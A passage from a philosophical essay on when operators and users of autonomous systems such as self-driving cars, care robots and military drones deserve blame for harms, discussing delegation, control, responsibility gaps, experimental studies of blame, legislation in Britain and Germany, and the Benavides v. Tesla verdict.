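- **Substitution:** the system takes a human's place in carrying it out.
- **Authorisation:** the system acts with her authority and in her name.

Instigation is not enough to make someone responsible for harm, because someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. Substitution and authorisation are supposed to provide the further grounds for responsibility. Both ideas go back to Thomas Hobbes, who used the term "artificial person" for someone who acts in another's name. Porter concludes that, because the car drives in Jacinta's place and with her authority, its results are as attributable to her as if she had driven it herself, even if she lacked control and knowledge when the harm occurred.

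Jacinta shares this position with the regulators who approved the car and the engineers who set the limits on its behaviour. Porter considers the objection that a car may also delegate to a human, as when it issues a transition demand. She replies that we can still trace responsibility to the people who delegated to the car. That seems right, because the engineers decided that the car would request a human takeover in such situations, and the car cannot answer for that decision.

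Judging Jacinta for the self-driving car's collision "as if she had driven it herself" may not be enough to make her blameworthy. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin discuss a very similar example from Thomas Nagel, in which a careful, sober driver cannot stop in time and hits a child who runs out from behind parked cars. Nagel says the driver will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. If we treat the collision as Jacinta's own, she seems to have the same excuse. To deny her that excuse, Porter would have to find something wrong with her decision to delegate, and what she could foresee at that time becomes important again.

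Porter could answer that attributability only requires Jacinta to justify herself, and that we would ask Nagel's driver for an explanation too. This is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion quite modest, since Jacinta may be able to justify herself fully.

### Whether the purpose justified the risk

Porter uses a separate and much stricter test for blame. A principal escapes blame for a harm only if she meets three requirements. She must not have been negligent. The risk assessment must have considered moral questions, such as whether the people exposed to the risk also benefit and whether they could avoid it. And her purpose must have been good enough to justify imposing the risk. A merely harmless purpose, such as fetching the groceries, is not enough. Porter's rule of thumb is that principals are blameworthy unless their decision to delegate was praiseworthy.

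Porter does not find Jacinta obviously negligent, and she leaves the moral assessment of the risk mainly to the regulators. Whether Jacinta is to blame therefore depends on her purpose in choosing the car. If she only wanted to enjoy a shiny new toy, she is partly to blame for the child's injury. She may not be if she chose the car because it was safer or less polluting, provided those benefits outweighed the risk. Regulators also need a good purpose. Porter thinks they are to blame for the injury if they approved such cars to show off British technology, even if they were careful about safety.

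Porter defends this strictness by arguing that autonomous systems impose an unusual kind of risk. They may behave in ways nobody expected, nobody may be able to intervene, and they may cause accidents a human would have avoided. Being hurt by a machine may also be especially distressing. A more lenient test would make it easier for people to avoid responsibility by blaming the technology.

These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that Jacinta did anything worse than a neighbour who drives to the same shop for the same groceries. If the self-driving car causes some accidents that a human would have avoided but prevents many more, the neighbour's trip is more dangerous. Porter could say that the neighbour is blameworthy too. She does ask whether Jacinta could have walked or taken the bus, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin cite Douglas Husak's view that people are far too casual about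 the dangers of unnecessary driving. But this criticism would apply to driving in general and have little to do with delegating to a machine.

The test also gives odd results when two people differ only in their motives. Suppose two women send identical cars on identical trips, and each car hits a child in the same way. One woman bought her car for its safety record, the other because she loves gadgets. On Porter's test, only the gadget lover may be to blame. Her motive may reflect her character, but both women exposed the children to the same risk.

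Thousands of other people make equally frivolous trips without hurting anyone. Porter, following Michael Zimmerman, says that someone whose car hits a child is to blame for more things than these people are, but not to a greater degree. If so, Porter's test is less severe than it sounds, because the gadget lover is blameworthy for the injury but deserves no more blame than anyone else who takes a self-driving car out for fun.

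### The operator who did not decide to delegate

The delegation argument applies only to people who decided to delegate. Porter notes that there are more low-level agents than low-level principals. In some organisations the principal is whoever authorised the delegation as a policy, such as a care-home manager or a military commander, rather than the person who hands the task to the machine. On this view, the manager delegated the lifting of residents to a robot, and the carer who positions it beside Tom's chair and presses the start button is carrying out that decision.

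A safety driver's position is much like the carer's. She may start the automation, but her employer decided that the car would drive itself, and it does so with the employer's authority. The trip does not serve her own purposes either, so it would be strange to ask whether her purpose justified the risk. Under the delegation argument, the car's actions are therefore attributable to her employer, not to her. She is still responsible for anything she could have controlled during the shift, including whether she watched the road. But the part of the argument meant to cover harms she could neither foresee nor prevent does not apply to her.

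Accepting the job does not clearly make the operator responsible, because agreeing to supervise the car is different from deciding to put it on the road. Her employer delegated the driving to the software and the supervision to her, so she is a delegate too. Still, she could not excuse herself merely by saying that someone else would have taken the job, because Fischer and Ravizza's test ignores what other people would have done but did not do.

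Porter discusses when human delegates share responsibility with the people who instruct them. Her example is a lawyer who evicts a poor tenant on a landlord's behalf, knowing the tenant will become homeless. Frances Kamm holds that the landlord is entirely responsible. Jeff McMahan replies that the lawyer's duty to her client may not outweigh the reasons against the eviction, and that she could resign. Porter concludes that a delegate shares responsibility if she knowingly does something impermissible that she was free to refuse, or deliberately departs from her instructions.

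A safety driver who watches videos during her shift is disobeying her instructions. A driver who has seen the cars repeatedly fail to stop for pedestrians, and who could easily find other work, may be wrong to keep supervising them on public roads. But most safety drivers are in neither situation. Supervising a prototype is a respectable job that may well prevent accidents, so accepting it does not by itself make them share responsibility for what the car does.

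Acceptance does matter for forward-looking responsibility, which is an obligation to see to it that something happens. Van de Poel and Sand (2023) point out in *Responsibility beyond control* that an organisation can assign someone a task, but the task becomes her moral responsibility only if she voluntarily accepts it. Robert Goodin, whom they quote, thinks this kind of responsibility requires a person to satisfy herself that a suitable process is in place, check from time to time that it is working, and step in when it isn't.

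Someone can do all this and still not achieve the result. In van de Poel and Sand's example, the director of a transport company is responsible for passengers' safety. She has to hire qualified drivers and make sure mechanics inspect the vehicles, but she has not failed in her responsibility if a storm causes an accident. Similarly, a safety driver who watches the road, reports faults and intervenes when she can has done what she agreed to do, even if the car kills someone. So accepting the job makes her responsible for supervising the car properly, and for harms that proper supervision would have prevented.

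Van de Poel and Sand also think people can take on a responsibility before they have the control it requires, as long as they can reasonably expect to gain that control. A new safety driver might accept the role on the understanding that her employer will train her. If her employer doesn't, she should ask for the training or stop doing the work. How much we can blame her for continuing without training depends on whether she could afford to leave.

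### Control over the risk

Johannes Himmelreich, writing about military robots, argues that control over a risk can be enough for responsibility. A commander may not know whether a robot will kill a civilian, but she can make this more or less likely by choosing where and when to use it. The idea is plausible. If a man spins the cylinder of a revolver with one bullet in it, points it at someone and pulls the trigger, nobody would excuse him on the ground that he did not control whether it fired.

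Jacinta controls the risk from her car in the same sense, since she decides whether to use it and can avoid streets beside parks. A safety driver on a fixed route has much less control over the risk. However, we condemn the man with the revolver because he had no justification for imposing a one-in-six chance of death on anybody. Control over the risk may satisfy the control condition, but blameworthiness also depends on whether the risk was acceptable.

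Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also begin with the risk that users take, but they reach a different conclusion from Porter. They argue that whoever was using the car when it crashed should not be blamed for the crash, because she was just unlucky and did nothing that other users don't do every day. On their view, users are responsible only for taking part in a practice that endangers other people. Taking part is not blameworthy, but it does mean that users should share the costs. All owners or users of properly maintained cars would pay a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps according to how far they travel.

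If there were one accident every two million kilometres and the average accident cost €100,000, users who shared the cost would each pay 5 cents per kilometre, or €750 a year for someone who travels 15,000 kilometres. If that person had to pay for her own car's accidents instead, she would have about a 0.75 per cent chance each year of a €100,000 bill. The average cost is the same, but sharing it avoids singling out a user who behaved just like everyone else.

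This seems fairer than Porter's test to a user like Jacinta. It also gives a sensible result for the safety driver, because the company that owns the car and profits from testing it would pay. But it settles only who pays for accidents that are nobody's fault. A user who let her car drive itself where it wasn't approved to would still be to blame for the results.

An operator can also keep some control over later events by making decisions in advance. Kate Devitt has proposed that commanders write advance directives for autonomous weapons, modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. A commander might permit attacks only on armoured vehicles, within a certain valley and before dawn, and require the weapon to abort if it detects a civilian. She can consider these instructions for days, whereas a supervisor may have a second and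 a half to veto an attack. If the weapon follows the instructions and destroys an armoured vehicle, the commander clearly had both control and foresight.

A car owner could do something similar. Suppose Jacinta had set her car never to exceed 30 km/h beside parked cars. With the child 35 metres ahead and the same braking as before, she would have had 3.6 seconds to begin braking instead of 1.5. On the rough calculation used earlier, about two thirds of the slower group of drivers would have braked in time, compared with 4 per cent at 50 km/h. If the car offers such a setting and she knowingly ignores it, that earlier choice connects her much more closely to the injury than switching the car on does.

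But a directive covers only what its author thought of. The commander who ordered the strike on the munitions factory could have forbidden any attack that would contaminate a village's water, but only if someone had realized this might happen. A directive also does little to connect the harm to a supervisor who had no part in writing it.

### If nobody's earlier choice was at fault

Sometimes an operator had no control when the harm occurred and had made no wrong choice earlier. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that this creates a responsibility gap. They say a gap would exist only if a machine did something for which blame was fitting and no human could be blamed for it. They argue this never happens. Either the harm was an accident, for which blame is not fitting, or someone is indirectly to blame because she could have prevented it earlier. If the operator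 is innocent, that person may be a designer, manufacturer or regulator.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more concerned about what they call control gaps. A machine has causal control over what it does, but it may lack moral control, which is the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Jacinta's car controls its own speed and steering but does not slow down for a child in striped shade. They think people have a duty to close such gaps until the remaining risk is morally acceptable, and suggest doing so through safety engineering, meaningful human control, social control, or machines that are themselves moral agents. If they are right, we should ask after a blameless accident whether anyone now has a duty to change the system.

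Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that there are several kinds of responsibility gap, and that finding somebody to blame would close only one of them. The table gives examples involving operators.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody could have predicted that a lawnmower would make the robot injure Tom |
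| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain her own actions to others | A carer cannot tell Tom's family why the robot she was using pulled so hard |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its actions to citizens | An army cannot explain a strike because a private company designed the targeting software |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duties and able and willing to fulfil them | A supervisor never questions a green light because she assumes that checking targets is the software's job |

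The two pairs of philosophers disagree less about the facts than it seems. If everyone connected with Jacinta's car has a good excuse, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a culpability gap, while Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call it an accident. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that such cases still cause problems. The more often people can legitimately avoid blame, the less incentive they have to prevent harm. Victims may find it harder to get compensation, and may look for a scapegoat, with the operator an obvious candidate. These are good reasons to design systems so that fewer people have an excuse, but not to blame an operator who has one.

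In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones: difficulty identifying who is to blame, and misalignment of control. Both might arise in the case of the child injured beside the park. Investigators may be unable to tell whether the child would have escaped injury if Jacinta had reacted faster. Or they may find that she had a duty to stop the car but only the engineers could have given her enough time to do so. More evidence would help with the first problem but not with the second, which requires a change to the car or to her duty.

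One might instead question whether responsibility needs control at all. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo 2026), a report on people who work with swarms of drones in disasters, comes closest to this. It draws on Maureen Sie's view that being a responsible agent is like being a competent participant in traffic. On this view, operators do not need continuous conscious control, but they must generally be able to recognise relevant reasons, respond appropriately in their roles, and answer to others through praise, criticism and reviews of what happened. However, guidance control does not require continuous conscious control either, and the ability to respond appropriately is itself a kind of control, which Jacinta did not have in the last second and a half.

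Van de Poel and Sand keep control as a condition for blame but show that it is hard to say how much control is enough. In an example they take from Gunnar Björnsson, three people independently pour a substance into a lake, and any two of the three amounts would have poisoned it. None of them could have saved the lake just by holding back, yet all three seem responsible. The same could happen with a weapon that fires if two of its three supervisors approve. If all three approve an attack on a clinic, none of them can escape responsibility by pointing out that the other two votes were enough.

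To allow for such cases, van de Poel and Sand suggest requiring only that the person's action would have made a difference in some possible situation. They admit this condition may be too weak. Jacinta would meet it easily, because taking the wheel would have helped if the car had detected the child sooner. The right standard must be stricter, or it would make her responsible for a collision she could not have stopped.

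Other kinds of responsibility require less control than blame does. Van de Poel and Sand imagine a man who has a seizure that makes him slap the woman he is talking to. He is not to blame, but she may reasonably ask him to explain himself, since people normally control their hands. If she is hurt, he should help her or call a doctor, which requires control only over what he does next.

Jacinta would owe the child's family the same things. She should stay at the scene, call an ambulance, and tell them honestly what she was doing when the car signaled her to take over. She should also report what happened so that the manufacturer can learn about the shadows. None of this implies that she was to blame. But if she lets the car drive itself down the same street next spring, before anyone has fixed the sensors, she can no longer say that she could not have foreseen the harm.

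## How observers and the law judge operators

A neighbour, a juror, or even Jacinta herself may blame her for the injury even if she had no real chance of stopping the car in time to prevent it. Psychologists have tested how closely such judgements match the control condition. Lawmakers have had to decide what to expect of a driver in the seconds after a transition demand.

### Blame for crashes the driver could hardly avoid

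In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues asked 250 licensed drivers to read about a driver called Robyn. Her partially automated car has been driving well for a long time when it meets a situation it can't handle and signals her to take over immediately. She fails to do so, and the car crashes.

Each participant read one of five versions. In one, Robyn is paying full attention to the road. In the other four she is distracted for a shorter or longer time. In two of these she chooses the distraction by looking for a podcast or reading the news on the car's screen, and in the other two her mind wanders to dinner or her holiday plans. Participants then rated how aware Robyn would be, whether she could take control successfully, and how responsible she, the car and the manufacturer were for the accident, each on a scale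 from 0 to 100.

The 238 people who passed the attention checks rated Robyn's awareness at about 81 on average when she was attentive and 34 when she was distracted, according to estimates from the researchers' statistical model. Participants who thought she was less aware also thought she was less able to take over, but they did not hold her significantly less responsible for that reason. They rated the car about 65 points less responsible than Robyn and the manufacturer about 56 points less, and they did not shift blame to either when she was less able to act.

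The non-significant result is compatible with a small effect but not a large one. Even at the top of the range that the data allow, a 40-point drop in Robyn's ability would lower her responsibility by only about 9 points. Beckers and colleagues think responsibility should fall with ability, and conclude that the public's judgements may be unreasonable.

I think the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Robyn was less able to act because she was distracted, and a driver who reads the news when she should be watching the road is usually to blame for being distracted. Participants may have traced the crash back to that choice. Many wrote that she had chosen to use the car and should have supervised it properly.

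Two of the results are harder to defend. Participants blamed the daydreaming Robyn about as much as the one who chose to look at the screen, although a wandering mind is much less clearly under a person's control, and the paper describes even the longer daydream as lasting only "a few seconds". The model also implies a rating of roughly 70 for the Robyn who was paying full attention, even though she had done everything her role required and the car had given her no warning.

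However, the story did not say how many seconds Robyn had to react, so participants may have assumed that an attentive driver would have had enough time. The researchers also asked how "responsible" each party was without separating blame from causal or legal responsibility. A participant could rate Robyn's responsibility at 70 because she was in the driver's seat and the law holds drivers to account, without thinking she deserved much blame.

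People do excuse drivers who have no means of intervening. Beckers and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants shifted responsibility to the car or its maker when the car had no steering wheel, pedals or override button. Observers therefore seem to care about whether a driver had strict regulative control, but much less about whether she could have used it. They may blame Jacinta more if her car had a steering wheel, even if she had no time to turn it.

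### When the human and the machine both fail

Awad and Levine (2020) compared blame for humans and machines in five studies. Participants read about a car that kills a pedestrian while two drivers share control, a main driver and a standby driver who watches and corrects mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver swerved into a pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver who made the mistake, and blamed a human about as much as a machine. In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing, so both were at fault. Participants then blamed the human more than the machine, whether the human was the main driver or the standby.

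In the first study, participants judged a machine that was the main driver less harshly when its standby was human (57 points out of 100) than when its standby was another machine (68 points), even though it behaved identically in both stories.

The size of this bias is less certain than its direction. The human received about 17 points more than the machine in each of the first two studies, 4 more when the car had to hit either one person or five, and 11 more when the story looked like a newspaper article. In the fifth study, of a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the difference was less than 3 points. A gap that small is a weak basis for predicting how juries will behave, although it ran in the same direction in 33 of the 40 demographic groups.

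Some extra blame for the human may also be justified, because a car can't deserve blame. The comparison is more troubling where the question was about the company that designed the car, because a company can deserve blame. Awad and Levine fear that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers when both the human and the machine fail, which would give manufacturers too little reason to improve their designs. But the stories didn't vary how much time the standby driver had or how alert she could have been, so they don't test whether people take an operator's lack of control into account.

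Weapons raise a different question, because the person who deploys one may be far away when it acts. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) gave 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany a case adapted from Sparrow. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Half read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and half that it was EMEX2, an artificial intelligence "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

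In all three countries, participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was a machine. He had no more control over the bombing in that version, since he ordered an attack on a factory in both. Porter's account of delegation offers a defence of this judgement, which looks like a mistake on a simple reading of the control condition. Nobody can call EMEX2 to account for the war crime, as they could Woods, so there is more reason to ask the general why he sent it. How much blame he deserves should then depend on what he knew about EMEX2, which the story left out.

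But participants also gave EMEX2 a moral responsibility rating above the midpoint of the scale, which most philosophers would consider a confusion. The average rating for the general and pilot together was about the same whether or not the pilot was human. Kneer and Christen relate this to John Danaher's idea of a retribution gap, in which people want to punish somebody for a harm although nobody deserves it. They warn that people might condemn an innocent operator or let a guilty one shift the blame to the machine.

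### Feeling responsible for a crash

Operators also judge themselves. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. Half a minute into each flight, a sound signalled that the drone had a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and that the participant had to decide what to do. Ten seconds later, the screen listed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

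A simulated AI assistant greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. On the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience one. They then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

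Those with a single option felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. The number of options made no significant difference as long as there were at least two. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not vary significantly between the groups.

Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice. But on the last flight, nobody had a meaningful choice in the sense that matters for the control condition, because neither participants with six buttons nor those with one could have saved the drone. Those with six felt more responsible because they had chosen, and presumably because they thought another button might have worked.

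This feeling is not evidence that she was responsible, though it is understandable and might be good to have, since someone who feels responsible may look harder for a way to prevent the next crash. If an investigator had asked these participants what they had done wrong, the group with six options would have blamed themselves more, but the investigator would have been wrong to treat this as evidence of fault.

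In the experiment, participants with only one option made better decisions on the first nine flights than anyone else, because the assistant had already chosen for them. Designers may be tempted to add a second button that nobody would sensibly press, since this would keep most of that benefit and restore the operator's feeling of responsibility. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. Their participants could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because it wouldn't have helped the drone.

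The participants were not professional drone operators, and no real drone crashed. A person whose drone had injured somebody might feel responsible even if she'd had only one button to control it.

### The moral crumple zone

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled a "moral crumple zone." Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

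One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the system was sending power to open it. They misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency water to the reactor. The design of the panel made their mistakes likely, but "operator error" became a large part of the public explanation.

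Elish's idea does not imply that the operator is innocent. Prosecutors charged the safety driver in Tempe but not Uber, and she could have been a crumple zone for the company and still deserve blame for not watching the road. The objection is that only she is blamed, and it is most serious when a company keeps a human in the system mainly to have somebody to blame, as with the shuttle attendant who has no useful power to intervene.

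A company might reply that blame keeps operators careful. If a safety driver knows that everyone will blame her for a crash, she has a strong reason to keep her eyes on the road. Excusing operators too readily might lead to more deaths.

This reply is partly right, but how well blame deters depends on how much control the operator has. Suppose attentive operators can prevent a crash in only 30 of every 100 emergencies, and inattentive operators in none. An operator deciding whether to pay attention has to consider how much blame she would avoid. The table compares three ways of assigning blame.

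| Who gets the blame | Attentive operator | Inattentive operator | Blame avoided by paying attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator, after every crash | 70 cases | 100 cases | 30 cases |
| Only operators whom investigators judge inattentive, if they are right 80% of the time | 14 cases | 80 cases | 66 cases |
| The same, if investigators are only guessing | 35 cases | 50 cases | 15 cases |

Blaming the operator after every crash gives her little incentive to be careful, because she will usually be blamed however careful she is. Blaming only operators who seem to have been inattentive works better here, as long as investigators are right more than about 59 per cent of the time. A camera facing the driver would probably make them much more accurate than that.

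The result changes if the role is designed well enough that attentive operators can prevent 95 of the 100 crashes. If the operator is blamed every time, paying attention then saves an operator from blame in 95 cases, compared with 79 if investigators are right 80 per cent of the time. So the deterrence argument is strongest for operators who can prevent crashes and weakest for those in a moral crumple zone. Even in a well-designed role, the rule would condemn some people who had done nothing wrong, which is Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's objection.

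The calculation also leaves out the employer's incentives. If the operator takes all the blame, her employer has less reason to give her more time, a shorter shift or a second person to help monitor the system. These changes might prevent many more crashes than her fear of blame would.

### Duties around a transition demand

Legislators can decide in advance who is responsible at each moment of a journey, and they distinguish most sharply between partial and conditional automation. With partial automation, the driver remains liable throughout. In *From semi to fully autonomous vehicles*, Bellet, Cunneen and colleagues (2019) describe the same principle in international law. Under the amended Vienna Convention on road traffic, drivers must monitor every kind of assistance system, even one that can take control of the car, and are fully responsible for a crash unless the technology evidently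 failed.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a different approach to cars that don't need a human to monitor them. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat is called the "user-in-charge" and can't be guilty of a driving offence for the way the car drives itself. If it runs a red light, for example, the authorities have to take the matter up with the company responsible for the system. The user-in-charge still has duties unrelated to steering or braking, such as making sure the car is insured.

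After the car issues a transition demand, the immunity lasts until she takes control or a set transition period runs out, whichever comes first. From then on she is answerable as a driver, even if she hasn't touched the wheel. The Act requires the period to be long enough for her to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and be able to cope if she doesn't respond.

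These rules closely follow the control condition. If Jacinta's car were authorised, she could not have committed a driving offence by failing to stop it within a second and a half, because the transition period could hardly have ended by then. The regulator would instead ask why a car that was supposed to drive safely during the transition had hit a child.

A single handover period has to suit very different drivers. Bellet and colleagues cite research that puts the critical time for transferring control at between 5 and 25 seconds, depending on the driver's distraction and surroundings. A driver who needs 25 seconds could lose her immunity before she is ready to drive. A court might then compare her with a competent driver who already understood the traffic, although losing immunity does not in itself make her guilty of anything.

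The Act became law in May 2024, but the scheme depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government planned to have it fully in place in the second half of 2027. A user cannot rely on the immunity until the government has authorised the system in her car. The immunity would also not protect a safety driver in an unauthorised prototype, although she may have less choice about what the car does than any private user.

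Germany's Road Traffic Act has had rules for drivers of highly and fully automated cars since 2017. The person who switches on the system still counts as the driver, even while it steers. She may turn her attention away from the road but must remain ready to notice when she is needed. She must take over without delay when the system asks her to, or when she recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using it are no longer met.

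In German law, "without delay" means without culpable delay, so Jacinta would not breach the duty by failing to stop the car in time if she reacted as quickly as could be expected. But in the second situation, a German driver has a stricter duty than a British user-in-charge. If a tyre bursts and the car begins to shake violently, she has to act even if the car has issued no demand. She can therefore read a book, but wearing an eye mask and headphones would be risky.

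This requires less of a driver than watching the road for hours, because obvious trouble tends to attract attention. The requirement would become unfair if courts decided after a crash that subtle signs had been obvious. For example, drivers can easily see striped shadows on a sunny street, but hardly any would recognise them as a reason to take over.

Records can help courts decide who was in control. Bellet and colleagues explain that the German Act requires automated cars to store the time and position whenever control passes between the human and the system, or the system asks the driver to take over. A court can therefore see how long a driver took to respond, though not whether she could have responded sooner.

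If people judge real crashes as they judged Robyn's, many will want to punish blameless drivers whom British and German rules excuse. Kneer and Christen warn that trust in the law could weaken if courts repeatedly decline to punish people the public wants punished. That risk is a reason to explain the rules well, and perhaps to publish what investigators find about the manufacturer, but a poor reason to convict a driver who had no chance to stop.

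### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Miami had to divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer under the older principle that the driver of a partially automated car remains responsible. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), his Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

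McGee clearly had enough control to be responsible. He could have left the phone on the floor or stopped the car before looking for it, and no one needs technical knowledge to see why a driver should not search for a phone at that speed. Tesla also said his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

Tesla argued that this put the blame on the driver alone. Similar arguments had worked before. The first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury found Tesla not to blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. But in the Benavides case, Judge Beth Bloom largely rejected the argument before trial, ruling that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective.

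In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury thought the way Tesla had designed and released Autopilot helped make drivers inattentive. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies total losses of about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the victims. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

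The jury held McGee responsible for his distraction and Tesla for its design, and did not let either fault excuse the other party. This seems right, because a company can foresee that some drivers will trust its system too much, and a driver who does so can still be at fault. The verdict is weak evidence against the prediction that juries will excuse manufacturers, since it is only one case and the jury still assigned McGee twice as large a share of the blame as Tesla.

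Those shares don't measure moral responsibility. Percentages in a civil case have to add up to 100 because the court is dividing damages, whereas blame has no fixed total. If Tesla had designed a much worse system, its share would have risen and McGee's would have fallen, even if he had done exactly the same thing for the same reasons. He might deserve less blame if the worse system had misled him, but his share would have fallen even if it hadn't.

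Tesla asked Judge Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. It argued, among other things, that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash* (2026). Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence more than supported the verdict. Tesla appealed, and in late September 2026 the case was still before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, which could reduce the award or overturn the verdict.

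The dispute on appeal is partly about whether McGee was deceived or merely reckless. The victims' side argues that the jury had enough evidence that he was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If he was, Tesla caused part of his ignorance, and he deserves somewhat less blame. But that would only partly excuse him, since he presumably knew he was supposed to watch the road.

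Business groups object that the verdict makes carmakers pay for their customers' behaviour. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a manufacturers' trade association told the court the verdict would wrongly punish companies for failing to prevent recklessness. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes a brief opposing any duty to fit safety features not yet standard in the industry. The objection has some force, because no manufacturer can stop every driver from picking up a phone. It is weaker where the company could cheaply have made the car detect that the driver was looking away.

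### Paying without being to blame

Punitive damages are meant to punish a company and change its future conduct. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers defended the award to the appeals court by arguing that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). This is a reason to impose the largest penalties on whoever can reduce the risk most. Tesla could change how every car with Autopilot responds to an inattentive driver, while McGee could have prevented only one crash by ignoring his phone.

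The law departs further from the control condition when its purpose is compensation. In Germany, the keeper of a car, usually its owner, has to compensate people it injures even if she did nothing wrong, with a narrow exception for events such as natural disasters. Compulsory insurance normally covers the cost. The driver is liable only if she was at fault, but the law presumes she was unless she proves otherwise. A driver who responded as fast as anyone could might therefore be held liable because she has no data to prove it.

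In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to find the flaw in the software or show that the user could have intervened.

These rules are compatible with the control condition because a person can be required to pay without deserving blame. Jacinta's insurer can pay for the child's treatment without anyone declaring that she did wrong, and the family doesn't have to wait for experts to agree about the shadows. But if a court convicted her of careless driving to make other users more careful, it would be falsely declaring that she did wrong.
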